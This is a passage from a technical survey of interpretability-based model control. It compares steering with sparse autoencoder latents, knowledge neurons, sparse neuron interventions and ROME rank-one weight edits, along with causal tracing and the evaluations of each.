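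These results depend on the quality of the descriptions as well as the latents. If a description is wrong, steering with the latent fails the test even when the latent has a clear effect of its own, and Wu and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to this. But the benchmark favours SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from the description of a latent. The dictionary might have no latent that matches a concept from another source.

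### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad and colleagues argue that many of the latents in AxBench were the wrong kind for steering. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to a pattern in the text, from *output features*, which make the model write certain words. To tell the two apart, they use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. The *input score* is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that also appear on this list.

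For the *output score*, they greatly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

output score ≈ (1 − r/V)p

The full definition subtracts the same quantity for the unedited model, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. V is about 256,000 for the Gemma models, so unless the token ranks very low, the bracket is close to 1 and the score almost equals p.

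One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength did not bring up the concept, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", but at too high a strength the model only repeated "hair".

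Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma models. Input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few latents scored high on both measures. About 60% of latents had an output score below 0.01. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this improvement is expected because the output score and the continuation test use the same list of tokens.

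AxBench provides a more independent check. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, increases of about 1.9 and 1.2 times. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting about 1.07 at both. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run had already beaten those scores, possibly because they used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent.

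Filtering also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. Each concept in AxBench comes with one latent, so dropping a latent also drops its concept, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all the concepts. The filter is good for finding latents that steer, but anyone who wants to steer towards a dropped concept still has no latent for it.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

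In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. They scored interpretability by having a language model write a description of a latent and then use it to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the latent. They scored steering by applying AxBench's method to 100 latents from each SAE.

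They compared the two sets of scores with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54), and there was no clear link among those with 520 or more active latents.

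Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were hiding a stronger link, so they devised a rule to select the effective ones. They amplify a latent on the prompt "From my experience," and compare the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after:

ΔC = log(p before / p after)

If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is log 0.25, or about −1.39. Latents with large changes in either direction become candidates for steering. The rule doesn't consider which token is now most likely, so it selects latents with a strong effect on the output, whatever that effect is.

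Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Comparing the two methods' scores directly gives smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers tried several candidate sets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-9B, the new rule did worse than selection by output score, averaging 0.143 compared with 0.389.

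After selection, τ for the link with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of this fall could be noise, because a selected set may contain only a few latents, but a more direct test gave a similar result. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. As measured by these tests, a latent's interpretability and its usefulness for control are largely separate.

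### Better labels and neighbouring latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report results more favourable to SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They also used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, but instead of relying on automatic descriptions, they matched latents to the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each of 11 sites and clamped each latent at an individually chosen strength. For several sites, the latents scored about as well in AxBench as LoRA had in the original study. Prompting still had the best overall scores, though its lead nearly disappeared on the concept score alone.

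Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than most of the automatic descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. But when Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original descriptions for both selected and random latents, the selected ones still steered better.

Jørgensen and Hansen filtered latents by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference, so latents that detected a tag well often produced it too. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by detection, however, steering did not improve. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the clearest matches.

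A single latent may also be too narrow, because large dictionaries often split one concept among several similar latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best for steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that including these neighbours would help. If so, the best edit for a concept may change several latents even when one of them has exactly the right label, and requiring a count of 1 would worsen control.

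### What one working latent shows

When a latent steers well, the experiment shows that moving the activation along its direction by the amount tested makes the concept appear. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly as a check on labels, because a label that fits one dataset may reflect quirks of that dataset. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for everyday control of a model.

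Successful steering with one latent is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that latent's direction to represent the concept. The edit may take the latent far outside its usual range, as with the anger latent at 30 times its strength. Different directions can also have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that their edits with SAE latents were nearly perpendicular to their edits with the logit lens, even when both brought up the intended topic. Each edit has a count of 1, but if the model has only one variable for the topic, at most one of the edits can follow it.

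The result also leaves the rest of the dictionary untested. If only 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 steered well, researchers could still choose from about 160 for a convincing demonstration. To judge the dictionary, they would have to choose the concepts before looking at the latents and count a concept as a failure if no latent works for it. Researchers in the larger studies all took their concepts from the latents' labels or chose ones they knew had a matching latent. Conmy and Nanda came closest to a fair test, since they took both of their topics from earlier work on steering, and they found a single latent that worked for one of the two.

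## Editing individual neurons

Unlike SAE latents, neurons are part of the model itself. If changing a handful of them changes a behaviour, the low count can't be a by-product of a dictionary's training loss, but it can still depend on how researchers search for the neurons and what they accept as success.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact stored in a model. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". In each of BERT's 12 layers, they read the 3,072 neurons inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function, at the position of the blank.

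To score a neuron, they raise its value from zero to the value w that it has on the prompt, and add up the effects on the probability P of the right answer:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the gradient, the rate at which P changes with the neuron's value. If P has levelled off near 1, the gradient at w is close to zero even when the model depends on the neuron. This method, *integrated gradients*, avoids that problem by not relying on the gradient at w alone. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if a researcher set only that neuron to zero.

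For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to the wording, they then keep only those that pass this threshold on more than p% of several wordings of the same fact. They start with p at 70 and adjust it for each relation, such as "capital of", until its facts have two to five neurons on average. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely reflects this target, and the experiments are more informative about how much about four neurons can do than about how many neurons a fact involves.

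Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead edited a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation, zeroing and doubling each lowered the probability by less than 2%. The neurons also differed from fact to fact. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations.

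A 29% fall is often too small to change the answer. For example, a probability of 0.60 would drop to about 0.43 and could still be the highest. To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the output weights of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. Because this edit writes the new answer directly into the weights, a success shows only that the neurons are active on the right prompts, not that they stored the old answer.

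### Facts, grammar and wording

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same selection method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which comes before plural nouns more often than singular ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, which they do not regard as knowledge.

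They also object that the effects are too small. Setting the number neurons to zero changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Editing a few neurons is therefore enough to shift the model's probabilities, but often not enough to change its answer. This objection matters more for intervention economy than the one about knowledge, because a neuron that tracks plural words could be a good unit whether or not it holds knowledge.

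Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, keep the idea of knowledge neurons but argue that they belong to a particular question rather than to a fact. They located the neurons for several wordings of each fact and measured what share appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the consistency cutoff by all three selection methods. When the researchers erased the neurons for one wording of such a fact, the edit's score for carrying over to other wordings was only 0.04. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The unit count for a fact can therefore be low for each wording but much higher for a single set that covers them all.

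*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found that the same neurons ranked highly for unrelated facts in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts. Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, apparently because these neurons mainly promote common words such as "the". The test covered only one layer and few prompts. Dai and colleagues had found that facts shared few neurons in BERT, so the result may depend on the model.

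Ablation can also make neurons look specific to a question when they are not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between two capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model's answer depended on the neurons staying near their usual values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular country.

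### Carrying information and using it

Neurons can also carry information that has little effect on the output. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguish the information that neurons encode from the information the model uses. A classifier trained on the activations can detect encoded information, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

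They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number in a multilingual version of BERT, reading the 768 coordinates of each word's vector at the end of a layer. To choose which neurons to change, they compared three rankings:

- by their weights in a linear classifier for the attribute;
- by greedy selection, using a classifier that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution); and
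- by how much their average values differ between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

Ablation revealed little, since about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could usually be set to zero without affecting the predictions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) similarly reports that removing most MLP neurons did not significantly change a model's predictions.

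Antverg and Belinkov had more success with *translation*, which moves each chosen neuron from its average for one value of the attribute towards its average for another, and moves higher-ranked neurons further. An edit succeeds if it changes only the attribute, for example turning "makes" into "made". Editing 50 neurons to change Spanish gender succeeded 37% of the time with translation and never with ablation. The table gives the number of neurons at which success in layer 2 stopped rising noticeably, and the success rate at that point.

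| Attribute | Linear classifier | Gaussian classifier | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 60 (39%) | 150 (26%) | 30 (38%) |
| Spanish number | 110 (28%) | 100 (19%) | 60 (35%) |
| Spanish gender | 50 (29%) | 80 (25%) | 50 (37%) |

For English tense, ranking neurons by the difference in averages led to half as many edited neurons as the linear classifier's ranking, with almost the same success. The Gaussian ranking was the worst for editing all three attributes, although its small sets of neurons had been the best for predicting an attribute.

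The third ranking's lower counts may come partly from larger edits, as well as from a better choice of the neurons that the model uses. Translation moves a neuron in proportion to the difference in its averages, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first. For an attribute with two values, it therefore makes the largest possible edit for any given number of neurons.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a similar gap between what neurons encode and what the model uses, in models that call software tools when they should not. Steering the neurons with the largest weights in a trained classifier worked no better than steering control neurons. Steering neurons selected by their contribution to the behaviour did work, and in one model it cut calls to non-existent tools from 53% to zero. Steering random neurons in the same layers slightly increased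 such calls.

### Distributed sparse interventions

The methods so far score neurons one at a time or by how well they predict an attribute. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) search across all layers for neurons that work well together. They define a neuron as one coordinate of an attention head's output, before the model maps that output into the residual stream. The three models they tested have between 69,632 and 147,456 of these neurons.

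The experiments used 12 tasks. Six require an answer that is not in the prompt, such as a country's capital or a French translation, and six require picking one of three words, such as the only fruit. A model can infer the task from ten worked examples, but it usually fails when given only a new item because nothing in the prompt indicates the task. The intervention adds a fixed amount to each of a few neurons at the last token so that the model performs the task without examples.

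For each neuron j, Ernst and colleagues first compute the *activation difference* Δⱼ, its average value with the ten examples minus its average without them. They then estimate the effect of adding this difference:

estimated effect = gⱼΔⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the right answer's logit, averaged over prompts without examples. Gradients can be erratic in deep networks, so they use a "robustified" version. It treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, holds the scale used in normalisation constant, and halves the gradient where two activations multiply, to avoid counting their product twice. These rules affect only the gradients, and the model's own computation stays the same.

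The n neurons with the largest estimated effects form the starting set. The estimates are unreliable for combinations, because changing one neuron can alter the effect of another. Suppose a neuron a₁ has the value 1 and passes it to two others, a₂ and a₃, and the output is a₂ × a₃ = 1. Adding 1 to a₁ alone raises the output by 3, to 4, and adding 1 to a₂ alone raises it by 1, to 2. Making both changes raises it by 5, to 3 × 2 = 6, but the gradients at the starting point predict a gain of only 3 for the two together.

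The method therefore refines the set step by step. Each neuron gets a scaling factor sⱼ, so that the edit adds sⱼΔⱼ to it. An optimiser looks for the factors that

minimise the average of −log p(right answer), with at most n of the sⱼ different from zero.

The method repeatedly recalculates the gradient, adjusts the factors and sets all but the n largest to zero, so neurons can enter or leave the set. Ernst and colleagues allow up to 50 steps and start from ten different points. They use one set for all of a task's prompts and test it on new items.

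Each cell in the table shows average accuracy first on tasks whose answer is not in the prompt, then on tasks that require picking a word from the prompt. The larger edits change as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (2,560 to 4,096).

| Edit | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.12 |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.43 | not tested |
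| 64 neurons, no refinement | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Thousands of neurons, no refinement | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| 64 neurons, refined | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.96 |
| Thousands of neurons, refined | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

With refinement, 64 neurons reached average accuracies of 0.86 to 0.98, and using thousands instead added at most 0.03. On many tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough. Sets of fewer than 64 neurons worked much better when the search could cover several layers instead of only one.

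A *function vector* is a single vector that researchers build from the average outputs of attention heads that matter for many tasks, and then add to the residual stream. It did much worse than the refined method, but sparsity isn't the only difference between the two. The refined method also fits its edit to the right answers for each task, which researchers don't do for a function vector.

### A lower count from a better search

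The table also shows that the count depends strongly on the search. In five of the six comparisons, 64 refined neurons beat thousands of unrefined ones in the same models. Without refinement, researchers might have concluded that these tasks need thousands of neurons. A comparison between neurons and SAE latents is therefore fair only if researchers search equally hard for both.

Refinement improves the choice of neurons and also gives each neuron its own scaling factor, whereas the unrefined edits multiply all the activation differences by one shared factor. In the definition of the unit count, refinement therefore improves the search for the set S and widens the range of permitted values v. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

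Without refinement, switching from the ordinary gradient to the robust one raised three of Ernst and colleagues' six averages for 64 neurons and lowered the other three. These results do not support their claim that the robust gradient helps consistently too. They did not test refinement with the ordinary gradient, so the robust gradient's value within the full method is unclear.

The count also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, because an attention head's output, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. A suitable rotation would combine all of an edit's changes within one head into a change to a single coordinate. An edit to 64 neurons in 30 heads could then count as an edit to 30 coordinates.

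Even testing every subset of a group of neurons may not identify one correct set. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 of their subsets on two-step questions. In one question about *The Lion King*, the model must first identify Simba to reach the answer, "Scar". Patching in the neurons' values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer "Simba". Across three small models, patching all 12 neurons had this kind of effect in 28 of 32 cases, and the smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each worked, so finding a small subset did not show which neurons were responsible.

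A single neuron sometimes has a consistent role. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Steering one MLP neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples.

### Neurons that recur across concepts

Ernst and colleagues also tested their method on AxBench, using 500 concepts for each of its two Gemma models. The method scored about as well as recent methods that add a trained vector when it used as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Limiting it to 1,024 neurons made little difference. Scores fell with smaller sets, but with 64 neurons the method was still on a par with the dense baselines.

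They then examined the 256-neuron edits for 150 concepts on which steering the 9B model had worked fairly well. The concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to food and religion, yet 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits. These neurons made up at least a quarter of an edit on average. A small set of neurons can therefore be effective without being specific to its concept.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that the recurring neurons support processes the model needs to express any concept. The neurons might also recur because of how the training data were made. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained each concept and the Gemma model wrote the ones that did not, so the activation differences include any general difference in style between the two models. That difference would be much the same for every concept.

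Related concepts shared more neurons. Ernst and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. Two sets of 256 that share 128 neurons have an overlap of 128/384, or one third. They grouped 135 of the 150 concepts into 26 clusters by overlap, and they judge most of the clusters to be coherent. One cluster covers personal struggles, loss and distressing situations, and another consists mostly of terms from biochemistry, physics and other sciences. The largest is a mixture that includes real estate, past-tense verbs and hadron physics.

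The two findings are compatible. The recurring neurons add to the overlap between almost all pairs of concepts, related or not, so the clusters must come mainly from the other neurons, whose selection seems to depend on the concept. The strength of this dependence is uncertain because Ernst and colleagues did not compare the clusters' coherence with that of random groupings. Related concepts also have similar example texts, which would produce similar activation differences even if no neuron stood for a particular concept. Ernst and colleagues did not test the recurring neurons separately from the rest. Such a test would show whether the concept-dependent neurons can introduce a concept on their own.

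## Rank-one edits to a model's weights

An edit to activations lasts for one run, but an edit to a model's weights affects every later prompt. The best-known weight-editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one fact by making a rank-one change, the simplest kind, to one weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, partly to test their account of where language models store facts. A ROME edit is a single change if we count rank-one updates, but about ten million changes if we count individual weights.

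### Causal tracing

ROME builds on *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that looks for the internal states a model needs to recall a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues run the model three times:

1. They run it normally and save every activation.
2. They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually spoils the answer.
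3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

They did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one. States in the last layers at the final token had large effects, as expected so close to the prediction. More surprisingly, so did states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one state there recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. MLPs seemed to matter most at this token. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

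Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### A matrix as a key-value store

ROME edits an MLP's second matrix, W, which in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 neuron values into an output of 1,600 numbers. The method treats the vector of neuron values, k, as a *key* and the output Wk as the *value* stored under that key. It assumes that training has found the W that minimizes the total squared error between each Wkᵢ and the right value vᵢ. A key is a pattern across all 6,400 neurons, whereas the search for knowledge neurons looks for a few individual neurons.

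Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They need a key k* that represents the subject, "Space Needle", in any context. To get one, they put each of 20 short random texts in front of the subject's name, record the neuron values at the name's last token, and average the results.

Next they need a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They replace the MLP's output at that token with a vector z of 1,600 numbers, and adjust z to minimise

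average of −log P(Paris) + λ × (KL divergence from the original predictions)

The second term uses the prompt "The Space Needle is a" and is meant to stop the edit from changing what kind of thing the subject is. λ sets the balance between the terms. The search takes at most 20 steps and does not change the model's weights.

The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that gives exactly Ŵk* = v* and otherwise fits the old keys as well as possible. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the old keys, V the matrix of their values, and C = KKᵀ. The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the new condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a column Λ of 1,600 numbers, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

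Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

and the condition Ŵk* = v* then requires

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Nobody has a list of the old keys, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so every row of it is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix has *rank* one. When the edited MLP receives some other key k, its output moves by v* − Wk* times

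s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

This factor is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to zero for everything else.

A small example has two neurons and two outputs, with W and C both equal to the identity matrix. The key k* = (2, 1) currently produces (2, 1), and the researcher wants it to produce (7, 6). The formula gives Λ = (5, 5)/5 = (1, 1). The new matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 2), so the rank-one edit changes all four weights. The key (1, −2) still produces (1, −2), because it is perpendicular to k*. The key (1, 1) is similar to k*, and its output moves from (1, 1) to (4, 4), three fifths as far as the output for k* moves.

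### One, 1,600 or ten million

The same arithmetic applies to the real matrix, which has 6,400 × 1,600 = 10,240,000 weights. The table compares a ROME edit with ordinary fine-tuning of that matrix.

| Count | ROME | Unrestricted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the change | 1 | up to 1,600 |
| Numbers optimised | 1,600 | 10,240,000 |
| Numbers needed to store the change | 8,000 | up to 10,240,000 |
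| Weights altered | about 10,240,000 | about 10,240,000 |

A ROME edit has rank one, the lowest possible, but it alters no fewer weights than fine-tuning. The choice between counting rank and counting weights also affects how ROME compares with other sparse edits. When Dai and colleagues replaced a fact in BERT, they added the same vector to the output weights of each of about four neurons. That edit also has rank one within any one layer, but it alters only about 3,000 weights in total.

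The edit's rank of 1 is also guaranteed in advance, because the formula gives a rank-one change for any key and value, even if W is filled with random numbers. Under the definition of the unit count, the menu U contains every direction in the MLP's output, and the researcher can move any distance along the chosen one. The figure of 1,600 is more informative than the rank because it shows how much freedom the search had. Whether the edit reveals anything about the model depends on how the edited model behaves on prompts that the researcher did not use to compute the edit.

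### The original scores

To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They used three main scores:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- The *paraphrase score* is the same share on reworded prompts.
- The *neighbourhood score* covers similar subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other physicists, and is the share of prompts on which the old answer stays more probable.

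These were the results for GPT-2 XL in 2022, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three scores. But the scores are lenient because they compare only two answers. An edit passes if it gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, even though the model would then output something else. Meng and colleagues also noted that the edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to put the Space Needle in a new city may still list it as a Seattle landmark.

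### Later tests of single and repeated edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested a corrected version of ROME on questions that models had previously answered wrongly. Evaluators usually feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer (*teacher forcing*) and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. Single edits in Llama-3-8b scored 98.7% under this procedure, but 69.1% when the model had to write and finish its own answer after ordinary instructions. In Llama-2-7b-chat, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

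Truncating answers hides many of the errors. In a smaller experiment with Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 78.3% when the evaluators truncated the answer and 55.6% when the model decided where to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. This may be partly because ROME's search for v* rewards the new answer and ignores whatever follows.

Repeated edits did far more harm. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and at most 2.8% of unrelated ones. The harm from changing 1,000 facts therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the harm from changing one by 1,000.

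In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine later methods that follow ROME's general approach. They edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On facts from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer 96–98% of the time for the original sentence and still gave it 67–77% of the time for the negated one. They describe this as a collapse on every dataset, but on one of the four the negated rate was only 4–8%. Editing may not be the only cause, since unedited models can also complete a negated sentence as if the "not" were absent.

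ROME's design makes this kind of error likely. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" cannot depend on later words. The edited matrix writes the new value there whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and the rest of the model has to filter the value out when it is irrelevant.

### Implied facts

If a model has really learned that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building, it should also conclude that the world's tallest building is in France. He, Chen and colleagues tested ROME on such two-step questions in GPT-J, a 28-layer model (*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, 2026). The edited fact supplied either the first step (which building is tallest) or the second (where that building is). They also tried inserting the same fact into several layers.

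| Layers edited | Accuracy, first step edited | Accuracy, second step edited | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

With an edit at layer 5, the model answered direct, reworded questions about the fact 92.5% of the time when the fact was a first step and 79.7% when it was a second step. The model could recall the new fact but could rarely use it in further reasoning. The proposed explanation is that the model identifies the building in its early layers and looks up the location later. A location written into layer 5 would then come too early, before the model has identified the building.

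In these results, one rank-one edit is enough if the target effect is a new answer to one question. If the target also includes the fact's consequences, six edits still fail on most questions and badly damage what the model knows about similar subjects. With a reasonable limit on side effects, none of the combinations in the table would count as a success.

Newer methods may not share this weakness. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that models edited with fine-tuning or a method called CaKE answer only about 30% of questions that chain edited facts. Models edited with the paper's own method, LEGIBLE, do better on these questions than the unedited model does on the same chains with its original facts. The low scores of earlier methods therefore seem to come from how they write a fact into the model.

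### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues used ROME at every layer and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strong. They took this as support for their account of storage. But both results were averages over many facts, so their agreement does not show that the best layer for editing a particular fact is the layer that stores it.

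Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Many facts seemed to reside well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, and measured success with the *rewrite score*:

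(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5.

If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should succeed most where tracing effects are strongest. Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between tracing effect and edit success in GPT-J was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero at most other layers. In their regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

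This figure probably exaggerates the case. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and another way of locating facts.

They also asked whether tracing might be more useful for a different kind of edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they tried the standard problem and four variants:

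| Editing problem | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard problem) | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run more probable |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject's tokens contain noise |

They applied four methods to each: ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They helped most with fact forcing, which copies the tracing experiment most closely. Even there, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit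 an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change has the most influence on the output. These locations can differ because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, which is close to Meng and colleagues' original conjecture.

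### What tracing did get right

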